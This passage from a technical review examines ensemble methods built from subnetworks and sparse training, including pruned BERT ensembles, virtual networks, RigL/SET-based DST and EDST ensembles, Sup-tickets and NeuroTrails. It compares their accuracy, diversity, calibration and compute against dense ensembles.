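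In the main experiment, a wide residual network trained for 140 epochs, and then six children trained for 10 epochs each, for a total of 200 epochs. On CIFAR-10 the children averaged 95.5% accuracy and their ensemble reached 96.5%. A single network reached 96.0%, and an ensemble of four separately trained networks reached 96.6% but took 800 epochs. On CIFAR-100 the ensemble of children reached 82.7%, against 79.8% for a single network and 79.6% for MC dropout.

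The children disagreed on 3.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images, slightly more than the 3.2% for separately trained networks, but they were also less accurate. If the separate networks were each about 96.0% accurate, like the single network, then dividing disagreement by error rate gives 0.8 for both groups. By this measure the children were as diverse as separate networks, even though they had inherited their weights from the same parent. On distorted images, the children's ensemble was 76.2% accurate, barely more than a single network (76.1%) and less than the separately trained ensemble (77.9%).

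Whitaker also compared complementary pairs with independent random masks, which is close to a direct test of whether overlap matters when the children are trained separately. With an 18-layer residual network and only 16 epochs of training in total, eight children reached 57.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with complementary pairs and 57.1% with random masks. Overlap made little difference, but the test is weak because only four of the 28 pairs among eight children are complementary. The other 24 overlap as much as random masks do.

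Six children with half of the weights each need three times the storage of the parent. When Whitaker gave each child a sixth of the weights, so that all six fitted into the parent's storage, the children averaged 92.9% and the ensemble reached 95.1%, which is below a single network. Orthogonal dropout reached 96.6% on the same architecture with a fifth of the weights per member, but it used carefully chosen weights and much longer training. Ten epochs of training may be enough to restore the accuracy of a child that keeps half of the parent's weights, but not of one that keeps a sixth.

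A variation on this method brings back random masks to remove half the weights gradually instead of all at once. It keeps each of these weights with a probability that starts at 0.5 and falls to zero over the first three epochs of fine-tuning. This raised the CIFAR-100 accuracy from 82.7% to 83.1%. Here the masks make the pruned network easier to train, and the random subnetworks are not ensemble members.

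### Subnetworks of pretrained language models

The same approach is attractive for language models because few people can afford to pretrain several. Kobayashi, Kiyono and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model*, fine-tuned different subnetworks of one pretrained BERT model. To find each subnetwork, they fine-tuned the model, removed the 10% of weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their pretrained values and repeated this until 30% were gone. In one version, they penalized a different random set of weights for each member, which made the subnetworks differ more.

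On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, five ordinary fine-tuned models averaged 83.5% accuracy individually and reached 84.3% as an ensemble. Five subnetworks found with the random penalty also averaged 83.5%, but their ensemble reached 85.1%. The members were equally accurate on average, so the larger gain comes from averaging more varied predictions.

Most surprisingly, the masks did not have to differ much. Without the penalty, masks found with different random seeds overlapped by 99%, and the ensemble still reached 85.0%. Its members were slightly more accurate than ordinary fine-tuned models (83.8% against 83.5%), which explains part of the ensemble's accuracy, but averaging also added more. Averaging can therefore help even when the masks are almost identical, provided that each member trains separately.

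The method did not beat ordinary ensembles on four other language tasks, because Kobayashi and colleagues could not find subnetworks as accurate as the full model. On a sentiment task, for example, removing 20% of the weights raised the ensemble's gain over its average member from 0.55 to 0.81 points, but it lowered the members' average accuracy from 91.4% to 91.1%. Both ensembles reached 91.9%.

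Running several fine-tuned subnetworks normally takes a separate pass for each. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) proposes a way to run them all in one pass for transformers, whose layers contain several attention heads that process the input in parallel. The method prunes different heads from several copies of one model and merges the remaining heads into a single transformer.

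### Choosing masks after training

Another method changes only how the masks are chosen and leaves training as it is. Tsymbalov and colleagues select dissimilar units, as in the regression tests described earlier. They measure how strongly the units of a layer correlate across a sample of data, then draw masks from a determinantal point process, in which the probability of keeping a set of units is proportional to the determinant of their correlation matrix.

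For two units with correlation c, the determinant is 1 − c². It is 1 for uncorrelated units and 0.19 for units with a correlation of 0.9, so a pair of uncorrelated units is about five times as likely to be chosen as a pair of near-duplicates. The method also divides each kept unit's output by that unit's probability of being kept, which leaves the average input to the next layer unchanged.

The method also worked for classification. Tsymbalov and colleagues ranked images by the uncertainty of the predictions and measured the network's accuracy on the least uncertain ones. The diverse masks did better than random ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, the method added about 2% to the computation, because the masks applied only to the input of the last layer.

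These experiments hold joint training fixed, so they show that the choice of masks matters by itself. But they concern the ranking of predictions by uncertainty, and do not establish that averaging over the diverse masks makes the network more accurate. Surprisingly, in the regression tests, deep ensembles of five separately trained networks usually gave a worse log-likelihood than MC dropout with a single network, and applying masks within each of the five consistently helped. One possible reason is that the five networks' predictions varied too little on these small datasets.

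### Many networks from shared blocks

Virtual neural networks are a recent example of how sharing and joint training can help. Hurtik and colleagues start with two ordinary "physical" networks of the same architecture and cut each into blocks. A "virtual" network takes each of its blocks from one of the two at random. A 20-layer residual network has 11 blocks, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible virtual networks. They train 10 or 20 of these together and average their predictions. Any two share about half of their blocks.

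The table compares 20 virtual networks, which together have as many parameters as two networks, with deep ensembles. It gives accuracy and, in brackets, the average disagreement between members. CIFAR-100-LT is a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have very few training images, and MobileNetV3 and ConvNeXt are other convolutional designs.

| Network and dataset | Two separate networks | Four separate networks | 20 virtual networks |
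|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 92.8% (9%) | 93.4% (9%) | 93.4% (8%) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100-LT | 39.5% (52%) | 41.3% (52%) | 40.7% (29%) |
| MobileNetV3 small, CIFAR-10 | 73.3% (24%) | 73.2% (27%) | 80.5% (52%) |
| ConvNeXt atto, CIFAR-10 | 79.9% (19%) | 81.1% (20%) | 83.6% (42%) |

Hurtik and colleagues summarise their results as higher accuracy with lower disagreement. This holds for ResNet-20 compared with two separate networks, but four separate networks do as well or better. With MobileNetV3 and ConvNeXt, the virtual networks disagreed about twice as much as separate ones. Some of this disagreement probably came from inaccurate individual members. If two MobileNetV3 members agree on only 48% of images, at most one can be right on each of the other 52%, so their average accuracy is at most 74%, well below the ensemble's 80.5%.

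Hurtik and colleagues' explanation for the gain is close to the co-adaptation account of dropout. A shared block receives inputs from different versions of the block before it, so it has to learn features that work with all of them. Consistent with this, the best virtual network from the ResNet-20 ensemble reached 92.1% accuracy by itself, against 91.7% for an ordinary ResNet-20. The comparison somewhat favours the method because it uses the best of 20 members, but it still suggests that shared blocks help at least partly by regularising each member. Shared weights seemed to do the same for dropout on MNIST, where an ensemble of small networks without shared weights did worse.

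When Hurtik and colleagues trained only on the averaged prediction, training was slow and the results were poor, which agrees with the earlier failures of joint training. They therefore added 0.15 times the sum of the members' individual losses. With 20 members, this gives the average member loss three times the weight of the ensemble loss. This weighting corresponds to a strength of g = 0.25 in the formula that Abe and colleagues used to reward disagreement. When Hurtik and colleagues added a further term that explicitly rewarded diversity, the model performed at chance level.

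Like BatchEnsemble, the method saves parameters but not computation. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, an epoch took 230 seconds with 20 virtual networks, compared with 72 seconds for four separate networks that reached the same accuracy. Prediction took about three and a half times as long.

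## Sparse networks whose connections change during training

Dynamic sparse training changes a network's connections only at regular intervals, which places it between the fixed masks of Masksembles and the constantly changing masks of dropout. One run therefore passes through a series of subnetworks, each lasting long enough to adapt to its mask. If changing masks can produce ensemble members that differ as much as separately trained networks do, dynamic sparse training should be more likely than dropout to do so.

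### Removing and regrowing connections

Two widely used algorithms are Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET), from 2018, and RigL, short for "Rigged Lottery", from 2020. They were designed to reduce the computing resources needed to train and run networks, not to build ensembles. Both follow the same steps and differ mainly in how they choose new connections.

1. Choose a sparsity, which is the fraction of weights that stay at zero, such as 80%. Pick the active weights at random and give them random starting values.
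2. Train the active weights in the ordinary way for a fixed number of steps, called the update interval.
3. Remove a fraction of the active weights, often half, choosing those closest to zero.
4. Activate the same number of inactive weights, with starting values of zero. SET picks them at random, and RigL picks those with the largest gradients.
5. Return to step 2. The fraction removed often shrinks as training goes on.

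Suppose a small layer has nine possible weights, of which four are active, with values of 0.8, −0.6, 0.1 and −0.05. Removing the two smallest in magnitude leaves 0.8 and −0.6. If the gradients of the other five weights are 0.02, −0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.05, RigL activates the weights with gradients of −0.9 and 0.3. SET doesn't use the gradients, so it could activate any two of the five weights.

An inactive weight has a gradient because the gradient depends on the output of the unit before the connection and the error signal at the unit after it, and both exist even without the connection. RigL must occasionally compute gradients for the whole network to find the largest ones, which SET never needs to do.

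Large layers usually get a higher sparsity than small ones. A common rule makes the share of active weights in a layer proportional to (a + b)/(a·b), where a and b are the numbers of units on its two sides. Under this rule, a layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a tenth of the density of one that connects 100 to 100.

### Trying many weights with few active at once

Dense networks usually have many more weights than they need to fit their training data, and this excess seems to make them easier to train. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Do We Actually Need Dense Over-Parameterization?*, argue that a sparse network can get the same benefit over time. It has few weights at any moment, but it can try most of the full network's weights in the course of training. They call this in-time over-parameterization and measure it as

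R = |A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ A_u| / N

Here A₁ to A_u are the sets of active weights after each update, and N is the number of weights in the dense network. With 1,000 weights and a sparsity of 95%, 50 weights are active. If each update replaces half of them, it adds at most 25 weights that haven't been tried before, so trying all 1,000 takes at least 38 updates.

A new weight also needs time to grow. It starts at zero, and the next mask update removes the weights closest to zero, so it must grow large enough by then to be kept. Liu, Yin and colleagues tested this with SET on three image classifiers. Shortening the interval between mask updates raised accuracy at first, because the network trained more of its possible weights, but accuracy fell rapidly as the intervals got even shorter. With intervals of only 10 or 30 steps, two of the three networks trained every weight at some point but did much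 worse than networks whose random mask never changed.

Longer training avoids this trade-off, since the network can try more weights without shortening the interval. It also gives the weights more time to improve, so Liu, Yin and colleagues ran a control that trained for just as long but stopped changing connections after the usual 200 or 250 epochs. Its accuracy was much lower than that of networks whose connections kept changing. Training dense networks for longer did not help, and made two of the three worse.

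On ImageNet, an 80% sparse ResNet-50 (a 50-layer residual network) reached 72.1% accuracy with a fixed random mask, 72.9% with SET and 75.1% with RigL. Smaller batches and a longer interval between mask updates raised RigL's accuracy to 75.8%. Doubling the training time as well raised it to 76.9%, about the same as the dense network's 76.8%. Over that longer run, 97% of the dense network's weights were active at some point.

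Trying more weights does not always improve accuracy, though. In an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with 95% sparsity, replacing half of the connections every 3,000 steps meant trying 24% of the weights and gave 93.94% accuracy. Replacing 90% of them at the same interval meant trying 35% but gave 93.78%. RigL also tries fewer weights than SET, because gradients lead it back to similar connections, yet it does better on ImageNet. Accuracy seems to depend on which weights the algorithm tries as well as how many.

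### How this differs from dropout

*Federated Dynamic Sparse Training* (2021) describes the benefit of trying many sparse networks as "temporal self-ensembling", which suggests that the final network retains something from all the earlier ones. Dropout has a similar ensemble interpretation, but dropout and dynamic sparse training treat inactive weights very differently.

| | Dropout | Dynamic sparse training |
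|---|---|---|
| How long a mask lasts | one example | usually 50 to 4,000 steps |
| How the mask changes | at random | removes the smallest weights, adds random ones or those with large gradients |
| Overlap between successive masks | 25% of active weights between hidden layers, at a keep probability of 0.5 | at least 50%, if an update replaces half |
| Value of a weight while inactive | kept | discarded |
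| Network at test time | all the weights, scaled | the last subnetwork only |

Dropout activates every weight almost immediately. At a keep probability of 0.5, the chance that a weight between two hidden layers has never been active after 100 examples is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about three in ten trillion. If activating many weights were enough, dropout would gain the full benefit in the first seconds of training. In dynamic sparse training, a weight matters mainly if it survives, because a removed weight affects the final network only through its past influence on the others.

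Dynamic sparse training by itself is therefore better described as a search for a good subnetwork than as an average of many. It becomes an ensemble method only when one saves several of the subnetworks and averages their predictions.

### Members from separate runs and from one run

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Ensembling with No Overhead for either Training or Testing*, build sparse ensembles in two ways. A DST ensemble trains each member in its own run of RigL, with its own random starting weights and mask. An EDST ensemble (the E stands for "efficient") gets all its members from one run:

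1. Train a sparse network with RigL for 150 epochs at a large step size of 0.1.
2. Train it for another 100 epochs at step sizes of 0.01 and then 0.001, and save the result as a member.
3. Replace 80% of its connections at once, raise the step size to 0.01, and return to step 2.

The sudden change in step 3 is meant to push the network out of its current basin. Both kinds of ensemble average their members' predicted probabilities. The table gives results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, with training compute measured in arithmetic operations relative to one dense network.

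| Method (CIFAR-100) | Members | Disagreement | Accuracy | NLL | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single dense network | 1 | – | 79.8% | 0.875 | 1 |
| MC dropout | – | – | 79.6% | 0.830 | 1.00 |
| EDST, 80% sparse | 3 | 12.6% | 82.2% | 0.672 | 0.61 |
| EDST, 90% sparse | 7 | – | 82.6% | 0.653 | 0.57 |
| Separate runs, fixed random masks, 80% sparse | 3 | 15.6% | 82.4% | 0.691 | 1.01 |
| DST, 80% sparse | 3 | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.623 | 1.01 |
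| Dense ensemble | 4 (3 for disagreement) | 14.5% | 82.7% | 0.666 | 4.00 |

On ImageNet, a single dense network reached 76.1% accuracy, and an ensemble of four dense networks reached 77.5% with four times the computation. The DST and EDST ensembles used members that were 80% sparse. The DST ensemble reached 78.3% with two members and 1.12 times the computation of a single dense network. The EDST ensemble reached 76.9% with two members and 0.48 times the computation, and 77.7% with four members and 0.87 times the computation.

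Comparing the DST and EDST ensembles is the closest available test of whether masks that change over time can replace independent training. Both ensembles use the same architecture, algorithm, sparsity and way of combining predictions, and each member has its own mask. With three members on CIFAR-100, the EDST members disagreed about a quarter less than the DST members, and their ensemble was 1.1 points less accurate. Liu, Chen and colleagues report that the individual members of the two ensembles had similar accuracy, so the EDST members' lower diversity is the likely cause of the gap. The EDST members were 81.1% accurate on average, and combining their predictions added 1.1 points. If the DST members were equally accurate, combining their predictions added about 2.2 points.

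On CIFAR-10 the two ensembles hardly differed. Both reached 96.3% accuracy, and their disagreement was 3.1% for EDST and 3.5% for DST. This resembles the earlier result for ensembles confined to one basin, which nearly matched deep ensembles on CIFAR-10 but not on harder datasets.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because several settings differ between the two ensembles with three members.

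| Setting (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) | DST | EDST |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point of a member | new random weights and mask | the previous member, or the end of the first phase |
| Training that a member does not share | 250 epochs | 100 epochs, or 300 for the whole set of three |
| Step size during that training | starts at 0.1 | starts at 0.01 |
| Total training | 750 epochs | 450 epochs |

An EDST member may therefore resemble its predecessor because it inherits the predecessor's weights, or because it then trains for a shorter time with small steps. Giving each member a long phase at the large step size might narrow the gap, but it would also remove most of the reduction in training compute. The two results in the comparison with the best EDST accuracy, 83.3% against 82.6%, also differ in sparsity and number of members.

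### What changing the masks adds

Liu, Chen and colleagues repeated both methods without changing any connections during training. In the one-run ensemble, disagreement on CIFAR-100 fell from 12.6% to 8.1% and accuracy from 82.2% to 81.8%. In the ensemble of separate runs, disagreement fell only from 16.6% to 15.6%, but accuracy fell from 83.3% to 82.4%, probably because members trained with fixed random masks are weaker.

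Changing the masks therefore made the members of one run considerably more diverse, but three separate runs with fixed masks were even more diverse (15.6% disagreement against 12.6%). On this evidence, independent training contributes more diversity than changing connections does. Disagreement rose from 10.9% when 10% of the connections were replaced between members to 12.5% at 50% and 12.7% at 80%, which is still below that of the separate runs.

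Training the members separately was not enough to make them disagree as much as the EDST members. Another baseline pruned one dense network and retrained it three times, each time starting from the weights it had after 5% of training. The three members had identical masks, and their disagreement was 11.1%. This fits the earlier finding that networks remain alike if they share the early part of training.

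More disagreement among ensemble members did not always help detect unfamiliar images. When trained on CIFAR-100, the three-member EDST ensemble distinguished house numbers from familiar images with a score of 0.859, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The DST ensemble scored 0.821, slightly below the 0.828 that one of its members scored alone.

### How strong the dense baseline was

Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that a DST ensemble can beat a dense ensemble with about a quarter of the training computation. However, the dense ensemble they compared against seems to have been weaker than it needed to be. Its CIFAR-100 accuracy comes from an earlier paper, which reported 79.8% for one network and 82.7% for four. Later experiments with the same architecture got 81.1% from one dense network and at least 83.3%, the DST ensemble's accuracy, from three.

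On ImageNet, each sparse DST member trained for 200 epochs. The dense networks trained for 90 according to a later paper, although their listed operation count fits about 150. Liu, Yin and colleagues had reached 76.9% accuracy with a single sparse network, using the recipe that Liu, Chen and colleagues used for each member. The dense network in the ensemble comparison reached 76.1%. If the DST members were as accurate as that sparse network, averaging two of them added 1.4 points, the same gain as averaging the four dense networks. In that case, the DST ensemble's lead comes from better members, and its real advantage is that it needed two members instead of four and far fewer operations.

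### Subnetworks from the end of one run

A run can also produce several members in much less time if they only need to differ a little. Sup-tickets, the method in *Superposing Many Tickets into One* (Yin, Menkovski and colleagues, 2022), collects subnetworks during the last 10% of a normal sparse training run. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it collects three, eight epochs apart. Each time, it changes some connections and raises the step size slightly before lowering it again. It then averages the subnetworks' weights and removes the smallest ones to restore the original sparsity, so prediction needs only one pass.

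On CIFAR-10, these subnetworks disagreed on 1.5% of test images with SET and 1.7% with RigL, about half the 3.2% for a dense ensemble. BatchEnsemble's members disagreed on 1.4%. The low diversity is deliberate because averaging weights works only if the members lie in the same loss basin. Yin and colleagues demonstrated this with a 95% sparse ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

| Step size at the start of each cycle | Accuracy of the three subnetworks | Accuracy after averaging their weights |
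|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 77.2%, 77.6%, 77.1% | 77.9% |
| 0.1 | 76.1%, 76.4%, 77.0% | 10.4% |

With large steps, the individual subnetworks were almost as accurate, but averaging their weights produced a nearly useless network. Dropout with weight scaling has the same limitation because it also uses an average of the subnetworks' weights. Members as diverse as those of a deep ensemble each need a separate forward pass.

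Averaging similar subnetworks is still a worthwhile way to improve a single network. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of an 80% sparse ResNet-50 trained with RigL from 75.1% to 76.0%, with almost no extra computation. Yin and colleagues found an improvement in 63 of the 66 cases they tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with dynamic sparse training.

The diversity of members from one run depends on how strongly the method disturbs the network between them. On CIFAR-10, EDST members disagreed about twice as much as Sup-tickets members. In *Sequential Bayesian Neural Subnetwork Ensembles*, Jantre, Madireddy and colleagues (2022) train a network that learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, and between members they shift every mean up or down by a multiple of its standard deviation. Letting the sparse structure keep changing after the first phase gave more diverse members than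 freezing it, but took more computation.

### Shared early layers and separate sparse heads

*NeuroTrails* (2025) combines dynamic sparse training with the branched networks of Lee and colleagues, whose members share only their first layers. Each branch, or head, has its own random starting weights and its own mask, and RigL changes the connections in both the heads and the shared layers. The training loss is the average of the heads' losses, and at test time the method averages the heads' predictions.

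The method is closer to several separate sparse networks that share some early layers. Because the heads start from different random weights, it does not show that changing masks can create diversity inside one ordinary network. The experiments varied how much the heads share, using three heads with 80% sparsity on CIFAR-100 and a base network with 12 blocks.

| Blocks in each head | Accuracy | Disagreement |
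|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.89% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 82.85% | 11.2% |
| 6 | 82.71% | 12.4% |
| 8 | 83.81% | 14.6% |
| 10 | 83.47% | 15.3% |
| 12 (nothing shared) | 83.59% | 16.0% |
| Dense ensemble of three | 83.62% | 15.4% |

*NeuroTrails* interprets the peak at 8 blocks as a "Goldilocks zone", where the heads disagree enough to improve the ensemble but not so much that they harm it. The lower accuracy at 10 or more blocks fits the earlier finding that extra diversity can hurt large classifiers. But the difference between 8 and 12 blocks is only 0.22 points, which is less than the variation in the dense ensemble's accuracy. That accuracy ranges from 83.3% to 83.62% across the paper's tables, with a standard deviation of 0.34 points over three random seeds where one is reported. Accuracy also doesn't change smoothly with disagreement, since it dips at 6 blocks and again at 10.

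A safer conclusion is that the method matched a dense ensemble with far fewer operations. Relative to one dense network, it used 0.85 times the operations for training and 0.47 times for each prediction, compared with three times for the dense ensemble. Two separate effects probably contribute. The row with nothing shared suggests that 80% sparse networks can be as good as dense ones in an ensemble. The row with 8 blocks suggests that sharing early layers does no harm and may help a little.

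On ImageNet, *NeuroTrails* reports an accuracy of 78.1%, compared with 77.5% for an ensemble of four dense networks. The ensemble's result comes from the same earlier paper as before, which used shorter training. *NeuroTrails* also trained a dense branched network with three heads, which reached the same 78.1% but took 2.6 times as many training operations. The comparison on CIFAR-100 is more reliable because *NeuroTrails* trained its own dense ensemble for it.

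### Language models

The language experiments used models with the LLaMA architecture, with 130 million and 350 million parameters, trained on C4, a large collection of web text. Two thirds of the transformer layers were in the heads. Lower perplexity is better.

| Method | 130M parameters | 350M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single dense network | 29.06 | 22.80 |
| Dense ensemble of three | 26.88 | 21.25 |
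| Dense branched network, three heads | 26.46 | 21.06 |
| NeuroTrails, three heads | 26.00 | 20.70 |

The sparsity here was only 10%, and the layers that compute attention stayed fully dense. Because 90% of the weights were active, the heads' masks overlapped heavily. Most of the heads' diversity must therefore come from their different starting weights, so these results are only weak evidence about the effect of masks.

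The improvement over the dense ensemble also has other sources. For the larger model, a dense branched network achieves 0.19 of the 0.55 improvement in perplexity. The remaining 0.36 reflects both sparsity and 11% more training, since NeuroTrails processed 4.4 billion tokens and the other models 4.0 billion. The extra tokens may have mattered because these models were small and had seen little text.

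The ensemble's benefit looks even smaller when it is compared with a larger single network. *NeuroTrails* trained a dense model of 247 million parameters and a three-headed model of almost the same size for the same number of steps. The dense model reached a perplexity of 26.59 and the three-headed model reached 26.48. More than 95% of the three-headed model's gain over the single 130-million-parameter model came from having more parameters. This agrees with the earlier evidence that one larger network can often match an ensemble.

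Averaging did not clearly improve performance on other tasks either. Across seven question-answering and reasoning tests, the mean score was 39.78% for the 350-million-parameter dense ensemble, 39.79% for the single network and 40.45% for NeuroTrails.

Transformers may need better ways to choose connections at higher sparsity. *Brain Network Science Modelling of Sparse Neural Networks Enables Transformers and LLMs*, from 2025, notes that existing methods struggle to maintain performance with very few connections. It develops a rule that chooses new connections from the pattern of existing ones, without gradients. NeuroTrails instead changed the removal step for its language models. It based each weight's probability of removal on its size, so small weights were likely but not certain to be removed.

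### Calibration

Sparse training can make a single network less well calibrated even if its accuracy stays the same. Lei, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating the Rigged Lottery*, trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 at many sparsity levels. Up to 95% sparsity, accuracy was comparable to that of the dense network, but ECE rose steadily because the sparse networks were more overconfident. Beyond 95%, accuracy fell sharply, and ECE first fell and then rose again.

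CigL combines a slowly changing mask with a dropout-like one to improve calibration. RigL chooses the slow mask, and a random mask switches off a further small share of the active weights, such as 10%, at every training step. Near the end of training, the method multiplies the weights by the current random mask once per epoch and averages the results into a single network. CigL reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 47.8% with similar or better accuracy.

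Lei and colleagues interpret CigL as an approximation to Bayesian inference, as Gal and Ghahramani do for dropout. But the final model is a single set of weights that makes one prediction. Averaging over the random masks scales every active weight by roughly its keep probability, so the method closely resembles weight scaling plus an average over the last epochs. Either regularisation or weight averaging could explain the better calibration, so the result does not require members with different predictions.

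They also found that switching off random weights at test time barely changed a dense network's accuracy but significantly reduced the accuracy of a 95% sparse network. Sparse networks have fewer spare connections to lose, which makes MC dropout less attractive for them.

In experiments by Liu, Chen and colleagues, averaging separate sparse networks gave better calibration than a single dense network on CIFAR-100 but worse calibration on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 8.6% for the single dense network, 3.4% for the three-member EDST ensemble, 1.8% for the DST ensemble and 2.1% for the dense ensemble. On ImageNet, it was 3.9% for the single dense network, 6.4% for the four-member EDST ensemble, 6.0% for the DST ensemble and 3.1% for the dense ensemble.

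One possible explanation is that the sparse ensembles on ImageNet were underconfident, since averaging lowers confidence and ECE penalizes too little confidence as well as too much. Results on distorted images, where networks are usually overconfident, are consistent with this. On those images, the DST ensemble's ECE was 5.7%, compared with 10.5% for the single dense network. Tuning each ensemble's temperature, as Lobacheva and colleagues recommend, would probably settle the question.

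### Fewer operations but not always less time

The amount of computation reported for training sparse networks includes only the operations on active weights. Graphics processors multiply dense matrices much faster than sparse ones, so most implementations store the full matrix and multiply it by a mask. The processor still performs the multiplications by zero. *NeuroTrails* found that without special support, the time per prediction was the same at every level of sparsity.

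Software designed for sparse networks recovers part of the saving. *NeuroTrails* used such software to measure how many CIFAR-100 images per second its models could classify on an ordinary processor (CPU).

| Model | Images per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single dense network | 55.8 | 79.8% |
| Dense ensemble of three | 18.7 | 83.5% |
| NeuroTrails, 80% sparse | 26.5 | 83.8% |
| NeuroTrails, 95% sparse | 52.1 | 83.1% |
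| NeuroTrails, 99% sparse | 68.6 | 80.2% |

Based on its operation count, the 80% sparse model should run about twice as fast as a single dense network, but it ran only half as fast. At 95% sparsity, it was nearly as fast as the single network, almost three times as fast as the dense ensemble, and 0.4 points less accurate than the ensemble.

Savings in training time are harder to achieve, because the program has to update its data structures as the connections change. Van der Wal, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2025) found that earlier efficient ensembles brought no actual computational benefit, so in *Multilayer perceptron ensembles in a truly sparse training context* they built ensembles in code that stores only the active weights. Their method restarts the network with new connections so that successive subnetworks differ more. In a summary of the work, van der Wal reports that the ensembles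 outperformed dense and sparse baselines on tabular data, and that the restarts increased the distance between the subnetworks' connection patterns. The networks were simple fully connected ones, which are much easier to run in sparse form than convolutional networks or transformers.
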